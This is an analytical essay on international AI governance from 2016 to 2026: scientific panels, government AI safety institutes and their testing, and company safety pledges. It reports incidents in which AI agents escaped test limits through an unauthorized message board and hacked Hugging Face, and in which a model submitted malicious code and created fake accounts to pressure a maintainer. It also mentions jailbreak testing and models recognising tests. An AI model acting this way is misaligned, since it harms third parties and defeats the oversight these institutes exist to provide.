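By May 2019, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest. The United States was the only G7 country that had not. According to WIRED, the White House considered the panel unnecessary bureaucracy that could hold back AI through excessive caution. The launch was planned for the Biarritz summit in August, but the panel's future was still unsettled in December, when Cédric O, France's digital minister, discussed it with the American chief technology officer in Washington.

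The American suspicion had some basis. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary from an American think tank, reports that France and Canada saw the panel as a check on the free-market American approach. It also reports that the United States joined in 2020 after all because American officials wanted to influence the panel's development and build a coalition to isolate China.

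The Trump administration disliked any association with the IPCC and climate change, so "International Panel" became "Global Partnership". Brookings attributes the new name to American membership. But WIRED was already using the new name in January 2020, while the White House was still refusing to join, so the founders may have offered it to persuade the United States to join.

Other changes mattered more. The United States supported placing the secretariat at the OECD and suggested basing the partnership on the OECD's 2019 AI Principles. The United States and some large European countries also insisted that governments keep making AI policy in existing forums. The partnership would supply practical tools for carrying out that policy.

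### The Global Partnership on AI, 2020 to 2024

GPAI opened in June 2020 with 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its aim was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy", according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. Its working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization. Any work on safety had to fit mainly into the responsible AI group, which Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, co-chaired.

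In 2023 that group did make one specific proposal, that developers should not release an advanced model to the public without a reliable tool for detecting the text or images it produces. Such a tool would help against deception, but it would not show whether the model is safe in other respects. Brookings found a "dearth of useful outputs" overall.

Most members had little influence over the partnership because centres in Montreal and Paris organised the working groups, which gave Canada and France control of nearly all the substantive work. The arrangement also complicated funding, because a government can pay an international organisation far more easily than another government's research centre. France and Canada had attracted members by keeping contributions low, voluntary or in kind. The uncertain budget led to frequent staff turnover.

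GPAI's (2024) concept note for its members gives the contribution to the secretariat as €54,000. If all 29 members in 2024 paid that much, the secretariat had less than €1.6 million a year. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The partnership as a whole had more than the secretariat's budget, because the Canadian and French governments paid separately for their centres, as the Japanese government did for one in Tokyo.

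The experts and the governments also disagreed about the task. Many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, which was close to the 2018 mandate, but governments wanted tools. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents. Experts who wanted practical results had good reason to work with that network instead.

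### The merger with the OECD

The agreement under which the OECD hosted the secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended it by six months and set up a small group, which gave them a choice between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and merging with the OECD's AI work while keeping the GPAI name. In March 2024 they chose the merger. The OECD (2024) announced it that July at a meeting in New Delhi, with 44 countries taking part.

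At the same meeting, ministers issued a declaration acknowledging risks to safety and security from advanced AI systems (GPAI, 2024). This was new, since the 2018 mandate had contained nothing similar, but the merger created no programme to investigate those risks.

The merger solved much of the funding problem. The secretariat now relies mainly on the OECD's regular budget, and the concept note proposed an annual fee of €20,000 for members that don't already contribute to that budget. The merger also settled that governments are in charge. They meet at least twice a year and approve the work programme and every official publication by consensus. Experts can still publish other projects under a related brand, but members must first have three weeks to comment, and the partnership's budget doesn't fund these projects.

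In 2026 the OECD still describes GPAI as an integrated partnership for putting the OECD AI Principles into practice. The 2018 promise therefore counts as replaced. The project passed officially to GPAI and then to the OECD, but the idea of an independent scientific assessment was dropped along the way.

### The International AI Safety Report

That idea returned in November 2023, when 30 countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support a report on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead it. The government says the IPCC's practice helped inspire the report's principles, but the British rules on who controls the text differ from the IPCC's.

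Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. If members still disagree with the near-final text, the writers can record their views in a footnote or an appendix. An objecting government therefore cannot remove a finding.

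Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team also issues shorter updates, such as the second "key update" to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in November 2025. These are useful because the subject changes quickly. In the second full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As of December 2026, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

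The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the first. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the UN panel's work. It has a separate section on loss of control and warns, as China's TC260 later did, that safety testing is less reliable when models can recognise a test.

The report depends heavily on one government. Britain promised to provide the secretariat until participants agree on a "suitable long-term international home", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In 2026 the secretariat was still in Britain's AI Security Institute, with help from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. No treaty would stop British ministers from ending their support, just as no statute protected the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. American support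 has already weakened. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, although China nominated an adviser for it.

### The United Nations panel

The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, following UN members' 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provides for 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They must declare conflicts of interest and publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Military AI is outside their remit.

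More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The secretary-general proposed a list of 40, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as the UN recorded. Ukraine objected to a Russian nominee's links with state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

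The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as its co-chairs. On 1 July it published a preliminary report on seven areas, from AI science and security to human rights and child safety. In the UN's announcement (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. According to Mila, the panel found the evidence on AI's macroeconomic and environmental effects too uneven for firm conclusions.

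Governments chose the panel's members but don't approve what they write. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a process closer to the IPCC's, in which an advisory council could change the wording of the final report and approve it, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. This was meant to encourage political support, but it would also have allowed the council to weaken an unwelcome finding.

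| Body | Who appoints the experts | Who pays | How often it reports | Do governments approve the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Panel on AI, 2018 mandate | Left open | Left open | When members ask | Left open |
| GPAI within the OECD | Governments nominate them; the secretariat can invite others | OECD budget and fees from other members; three countries fund their own centres | No fixed interval | Yes, by consensus |
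| International AI Safety Report | The chair appoints the writers; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | Mainly the British government | Every year, with shorter updates | No |
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Every year, with optional briefs | No |

The UN panel's main weakness is funding, because the General Assembly gave it no new budget. Its future is also uncertain, because governments may decide whether to continue its mandate during a review in 2027. Its first comprehensive report is due that year, and its members' terms don't end until February 2029.

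### Why the first panel achieved so little

Brookings blames GPAI's difficulties on its structure, its budget and above all its unclear mission. The Safety Report supports the point about the mission. It had a narrow question, a chair who could settle disputes and a deadline, and an interim version came out six months after the Bletchley Park summit. France and Canada needed two years to launch GPAI, and its experts and governments never agreed on its purpose.

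A broad subject was probably not the main problem, though. The UN panel covers at least as much as the International Panel on AI would have, yet it published its preliminary report less than five months after its appointment. The UN panel had to report every year and present the result at a meeting of governments. The International Panel on AI had no such duty or meeting, and could have gone years without producing an assessment if no member had asked for one. Breadth still has drawbacks, as the gaps in the UN panel's first report show.

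GPAI's defenders can argue that it kept experts and officials in contact until governments wanted a scientific assessment. It nearly doubled its membership in four years, adding countries such as Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, which Brookings calls an impressive diplomatic achievement. CIRSD, a Belgrade-based policy centre, thought GPAI had perhaps the strongest state support of any international AI organisation. Bengio went from GPAI's working group to the Safety Report and then to the UN panel, and the OECD now nominates an adviser to the Safety Report.

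This shows that some of the same people were involved, but not that GPAI made the later bodies possible. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so the British government could easily have found him without GPAI. The official accounts trace the Safety Report to Bletchley Park, and the UN panel to the 2024 agreement and an earlier UN advisory group. GPAI also never included China, which nominated an adviser to the Safety Report and has taken part in the UN's work. On the available evidence, GPAI's contacts helped the OECD, which gained six more countries and a larger network of experts, more than they helped either body that now assesses AI's risks.

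## Government AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

An AI safety institute is a government body that runs its own tests on advanced models, sometimes before their public release, whereas the scientific panels on AI review published research. Britain and the United States opened the first two institutes in November 2023. This gave them public employees whose job is to find out whether AI systems are dangerous, which hardly any early strategy had provided. The British institute still needs developers' permission to test their new models, because ministers have not passed the law they promised in 2024. In 2026 the American government began to influence which models companies release, but by October it had not published its rules for doing so.

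### How an institute tests a model

Developers give the institute access to a new model before release, usually under a voluntary agreement. Ideally, they also supply a version with the safeguards switched off, so that testers can measure what the model can do with and without them. Testers can download open-weight models without permission, but once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw them.

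The testers ask the model questions on subjects such as biology and chemistry and compare its answers with those of experts. They try to trick it into answering requests that it should refuse. They also let it work as an agent on a sealed-off computer network, for instance to see whether it can break into a practice target. The British institute measures hacking skill by the length of the tasks that a model can complete reliably. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Parliament that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The institute's earlier estimate was eight months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At the earlier rate, the length would grow a little less than threefold in a year; at the newer rate, it would grow more than fivefold.

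The developer normally sees the results first, and the public may get only a summary. In November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two institutes published a joint report on their pre-release tests of the model. The American institute had got around most of the safeguards it tested.

The developer decides what to do after a bad result. It can fix the fault and ask for another test, delay the release, or release the model anyway. Neither institute had the power to stop a release in 2024. Still, developers often have good reason to fix what testers find. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

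Even if a developer holds a model back, others may soon release one with similar abilities. The AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If an institute finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, defenders may have about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

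### The British and American institutes

The British institute grew out of the government's £100 million taskforce on frontier AI, and the American one was part of NIST, the measurement agency. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in its first budget, for 2024. The £100 million was meant to last longer than a year, but the British institute still started with much more money, even though most of the companies the British institute wanted to examine were American.

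| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| First public money | £100 million, for the taskforce before it | Up to $10 million |
| Original home | Science department | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Name since 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Basis for testing unreleased models | Developers' consent | Developers' consent, under a voluntary framework since June 2026 |

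The British institute has over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has recruited them on lower salaries than companies pay. But a body like this depends heavily on a few people. Jade Leung, who helped build up its technical research, stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She stayed on as vice-chair, but left the full-time post during the busiest months in the institute's history.

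Its current budget is less clear. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, reports another £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but gives no separate figure for testing.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British government replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to test American systems under voluntary agreements, assess foreign ones and guard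 against burdensome regulation by other governments.

The institutes' testing changed less than their names did. Both continued to test whether models could help with hacking or biological weapons, and the British institute kept working on loss of control. The American institute did focus more on foreign competitors. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison in which agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. The finding is useful to anyone choosing a model, but it also promoted American products.

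Both institutes have survived a change of governing party, and both count as funded and institutionalized. Neither government founded its institute by statute. Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the British institute's parent department in July 2026, but the institute survived, and its website continued to describe it as a directorate of that department.

### The British promise of a law

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and a ban on making sexually explicit deepfakes. After Labour won, ministers said in that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, that they would seek to establish appropriate legislation on the most powerful models, but they listed no AI bill.

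Kyle was more definite in November 2024, when he said he would legislate within the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. He also planned to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with its own leadership and outside ministers' day-to-day control. Ministers had once promised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation similar independence, then dropped the idea.

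In June 2025 ministers delayed the AI bill by at least a year. They wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. In answers to MPs in July and October, ministers gave no date for it, and the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

Widening the bill was probably a mistake if the aim was to pass it. The 2024 promise concerned a few companies that had already agreed to be tested, and a short bill could have made those agreements binding. Copyright, by contrast, set the music, film and publishing industries against technology companies. Ministers may also have been reluctant to regulate American developers while the Trump administration opposed foreign rules on them.

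The government kept the other half of its promise. Narayan said in his October speech that he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Such a ban has few opponents and needs no technical institute to enforce it. The half on powerful models does not fit neatly into any of the five statuses. Ministers have not abandoned it, and the next election need not be held until 2029, but more than two years after the promise they have published no bill and set no date for one.

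### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorized message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to Narayan, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked him whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

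The institute had its own incident that month, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. It had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Testers need some freedom to use such settings to find out what a model can do, but the incident shows that a public body's tests can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

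In his written statement of 7 September, Narayan told MPs about these and other cases in which operators had left an agent to work on a task for hours or days and it had acted in ways they had not anticipated. He said that people's ability to understand, secure and control such systems had to advance along with the systems' capabilities. Two weeks later, in a letter to another committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not promise a bill.

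The measures of 12 October went further, though mostly in areas where the government already had plans. They appear in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026):

| Measure | What the government undertook to do |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI in cyber defence | Extend pilots that had helped find and fix over 1,000 possible vulnerabilities |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Explore changes to protect essential services, including from loss of control over AI |
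| Near misses | Look at how to identify and report them |
| Incidents involving AI agents | Work out how the state should respond |
| The newest models | Continue evaluations already under way |

Only the first and last rows describe work that outsiders could soon check. The others list promises to think about a problem. The cyber bill imposes legal duties, but mainly on those who run essential services, data centres and IT systems. It can make a hospital better prepared for a rogue agent, but it doesn't require the agent's developer to show that the model is safe.

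Narayan began his speech that day with the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors. The AI Security Institute has the opposite problem, with plenty of inspectors but no act to enforce. Narayan could only ask companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

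In November, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), identified ten gaps, including no statutory powers to obtain access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. Another gap concerned what companies do with models internally, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test.

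On 29 November the institute's directors gave the government their most serious public warning, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They believed, though they "remain[ed] highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and AI that improves itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

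Burnham published the letter the next day and told MPs that people must always keep control over AI systems. He called for an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risks, and he set up and chaired a cabinet committee on AI. The Prime Minister's Office offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation. Ministers thus responded to a warning that safety techniques might fail by offering voluntary testing by the institute, the arrangement they had promised in 2024 to replace.

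### American control over releases

President Trump's June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order contained the basis for a workable system of regulation but regretted that Trump had not made the framework mandatory.

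The administration soon put pressure on developers by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return to service until 1 July. Export controls allow the department to require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. A developer that serves customers worldwide through one online service can't easily tell which of them are foreign, so the quickest way to comply is probably to switch the model off for everyone. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

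By July the administration was choosing which companies and organisations could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The June withdrawal is the strongest evidence for this. After seeing a rival lose two models for almost three weeks, a developer would take a large commercial risk by declining a "voluntary" review. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, take the same view, describing a bill that would require approval for every advanced model as a formal version of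 what the administration already does.

The White House can correctly answer that no law obliges a developer to wait for permission, and that export controls on particular models are an ordinary use of an existing power. But this makes the system look worse in one respect, because someone who applies for a normal licence can read the criteria and challenge a refusal. In mid-October 2026 the administration had still not published its framework, so according to Conner it was unclear which models it covered, or whether a participating developer could share a model with a foreign government. In June, Heath (2026) had objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass normal rule-making and accountability.

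It is therefore fair to call this licensing in practice, but there is little public evidence on whether it makes models safer. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials are holding back models because tests revealed real dangers or to keep an advantage over other countries. The 2016 planners had left open who could hold back a system without assurance of its safety. Ten years later, the government found that it could, but it had not publicly settled what assurance it wanted.

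### External auditors and the bills in Congress

In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety with the White House. Before the accord was released, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted that it raised questions about enforcement. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the White House published dates that the companies had agreed with its Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence.

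| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The external audit remains voluntary, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, although it is sometimes described as a requirement. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The company would also be paying the auditor, and the standards for the controls are not due until a month after the auditor is hired. The dates are still an improvement on the September text, because journalists can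 ask each company in January for the name of its auditor.

The task force held its first meeting in October. It commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked one of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, to set up a way to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Three bills would replace some of this with law. Under each of them, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have advanced models evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

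| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, which apply before internal use as well as release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

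The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious proposal. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties through unintended actions. The act would turn CAISI from a testing body that relies on consent into one of the most powerful AI regulators in the world.

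The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about twelvefold in that time. The act is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, though it has only one Republican backer. The present Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

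### The network of institutes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, chaired by the United States. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. Most of the members' institutes could advise and test but not regulate. The exception was the EU's AI Office, which had regulatory powers.

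The members wanted to test models in comparable ways. Two institutes that set up a test slightly differently can get different scores for the same model, and a developer could then quote whichever result it preferred. To avoid this, members ran joint exercises, including one on AI agents in 2025. It also helps that several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, a free testing framework that the British institute wrote.

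In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over its coordination. The new name left out "safety", as the names of the British and American institutes already did. It fits the joint exercises well, and it probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. But measuring models is only part of the network's original purpose. Two institutes can agree on how often a model helps a hacker and still disagree about whether anyone should release it, and the network has no procedure for settling such disagreements.

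In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, even though both countries belonged to the network and Britain coordinated it. The developers restored access after 17 days. The Cabinet Office then announced that evaluations of the latest models were under way, after work with the companies "and the US Government". This wording suggests that Britain now needs the agreement of both.

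### Can access rest on goodwill?

The voluntary arrangement has worked well in some ways. It let the British institute begin testing soon after it was founded, whereas the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Besides legal access to a model, testers need versions without safeguards and engineers who will explain odd results, and a company that resents an inspection can obey the law but help very little. Companies benefit as well, because the institute's experts may find a fault before criminals do.

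In the letter of 29 November, the institute told the prime minister that developers' safety techniques might not be good enough. This is evidence against the concern that depending on companies' goodwill could make an institute timid about criticising them.

The September interruption is more serious evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from it that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted, and they suggest that it also build up other work, such as setting requirements for private testing firms. The interruption lasted 17 days, more than half of the 30 days that the American framework allows for a review before release. If a developer had launched a model in that period, the British institute would have had to test it at the same time as everyone else, including attackers. Nothing suggests that Britain or the institute had offended the developers, who acted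 at the request of a third party that had far more power over them.

A British statute would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could forbid companies to offer a frontier model in Britain until the institute had tested it. A developer that received an informal request from Washington could then cite its legal duty and refuse, or would at least have to give up British customers to comply. But if the American government used export controls to forbid sharing a model, the developer would have to obey, and Britain would get the model later or not at all.

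The law would make more difference in ordinary disputes, when a developer is in a hurry, wants to hide a bad result or uses a dangerous model only within the company, because goodwill is least reliable then. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company would lose less by leaving it. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, does not have this problem. It already has the power to stop a release but has no published standard for when to use it.

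## The international safety pledges, 2023 to 2026

Like the testing institutes, almost all the AI safety pledges that governments and companies have made to each other since 2023 depend on companies' goodwill. Governments and companies made these pledges at four summits and, after the incidents of summer 2026, in several separate statements. Only two pledges specified both what would be produced and by when, and both were made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Most of the leading companies kept their pledge, at least on paper, but the governments did not keep theirs.

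None of the texts below set aside public money for safety.

| Pledge | Main promise | Signatories | Deadline | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Study frontier risks together, build national policies on them and support a research network | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | None | Nobody named | Partly carried out, through the International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes |
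| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Develop proposals for shared thresholds of severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | Paris summit, February 2025 | Nobody named | No shared thresholds |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework, and hold back models that are too dangerous | 16 companies, later 20 | Paris summit, February 2025 | Companies report on themselves | Most large developers have a framework; some have loosened theirs |
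| Paris statement, February 2025 | Make AI inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy | 58 countries, later 61, with the EU and the African Union | None | Nobody named | No safety task definite enough to check |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Cooperate on access, skills and trusted AI through voluntary platforms | 87 countries and two organisations; later 91 endorsers | None | Nobody named | No safety task definite enough to check |
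| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Asks for compulsory testing, and for UN members to explore a new institution | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | None | The proposed institution | No such institution |
| US–China agreement, September 2026 | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Two governments | Talks planned for November | The two governments | Further agreement on military AI, with no method |
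| Paris Call, November 2026 | Build shutdown mechanisms, publish test results and share incident reports | Nine governments and nine companies | None | National authorities and outside evaluators | Less than a month old |

### Bletchley Park

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, mainly agreed on what the problem was. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through misuse or because a system did not do what people intended. Seven years earlier, American planners had concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on policy.

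The declaration's commitments were much weaker than its warning. Governments resolved to identify risks and act on them "as appropriate", and they only encouraged developers to be open about their plans. They also looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and did so. The more practical results came alongside the declaration. A minister listed them in a statement to the UK Parliament: the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, the new British institute, and the safety policies that companies had published at the government's urging before the summit.

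Four major developers also agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the British institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the science department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul spoke for themselves. Some developers did allow tests before release later that year, so the promise was partly kept, though late.

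### Seoul's two promises with one deadline

The Seoul summit produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian government reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The ministers made a more specific commitment to develop shared thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer added safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples: a model that could give real help to someone who wants a chemical or biological weapon, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. Ministers wanted proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. China took part in the talks but is not listed as a signatory.

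A shared threshold would have stopped each developer from deciding for itself what is too dangerous, but the ministers settled very little about where the thresholds should lie. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* noted the lack of detail, and the criteria it quotes range from a model's capabilities and safeguards to its "reach" and "other relevant risk factors". The Paris statement nine months later contained no thresholds, and no later summit agreed any. Nine months was a short time for 27 governments to agree on a new kind of measurement, but they didn't set a new date after missing the first. The commitment counts as dropped, although no government has said so.

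The companies' promise was the most detailed of the three. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, commits each company to assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. The company must also set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and describe what it will do if it can't. In the extreme case, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company had to publish a framework covering all this by the Paris summit.

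The first 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. More joined later, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) recorded in February 2025.

The text gives companies a lot of discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". A company can change its approach if it publishes its reasons, so it could avoid crossing a threshold by moving it. It can also keep details secret if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

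### Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

Publishing a document by a fixed date is easy to check, and the record is fairly good:

| Timing | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic and OpenAI (2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Between Seoul and Paris | Naver, and then Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft in the last days before the deadline |
| Late | xAI, with a draft in February 2025 and a final version that August |
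| Nothing by the deadline | Several signatories, including Inflection AI, Mistral AI and Zhipu |

Meta, Amazon and Microsoft went almost nine months without a framework, then each produced one within about a week of each other in early February 2025, which suggests that the deadline worked. xAI promised its final version within three months of the draft but took six.

The practice spread after that. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and note that a few jurisdictions have begun to require such practices by law. California, for example, has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, and the EU's code of practice also calls for one. By then, Seoul's signatories had published several frameworks that legislators could consult as examples.

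In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores were low, ranging from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent. Almost no company had given a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or specified the capability level at which it would pause development.

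This standard is stricter than the Seoul text, which lets companies define thresholds by capabilities or safeguards and doesn't require a number. It is also hard for AI developers to meet, because they have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, while nuclear operators have decades of accident data. But the Seoul text does require that someone be able to tell when a threshold has been crossed, so the missing pause levels are a failure by that standard too.

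The SaferAI scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct. The nearest evidence on conduct concerns an older set of promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. A team that included Stanford researchers scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models' weights, the files that a thief would need to run a copy. As with the Stanford audit of federal agencies, a low score may mean only that a company did not disclose what it had done. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so a zero in this category is weaker evidence of a broken promise than the failure to publish a framework.

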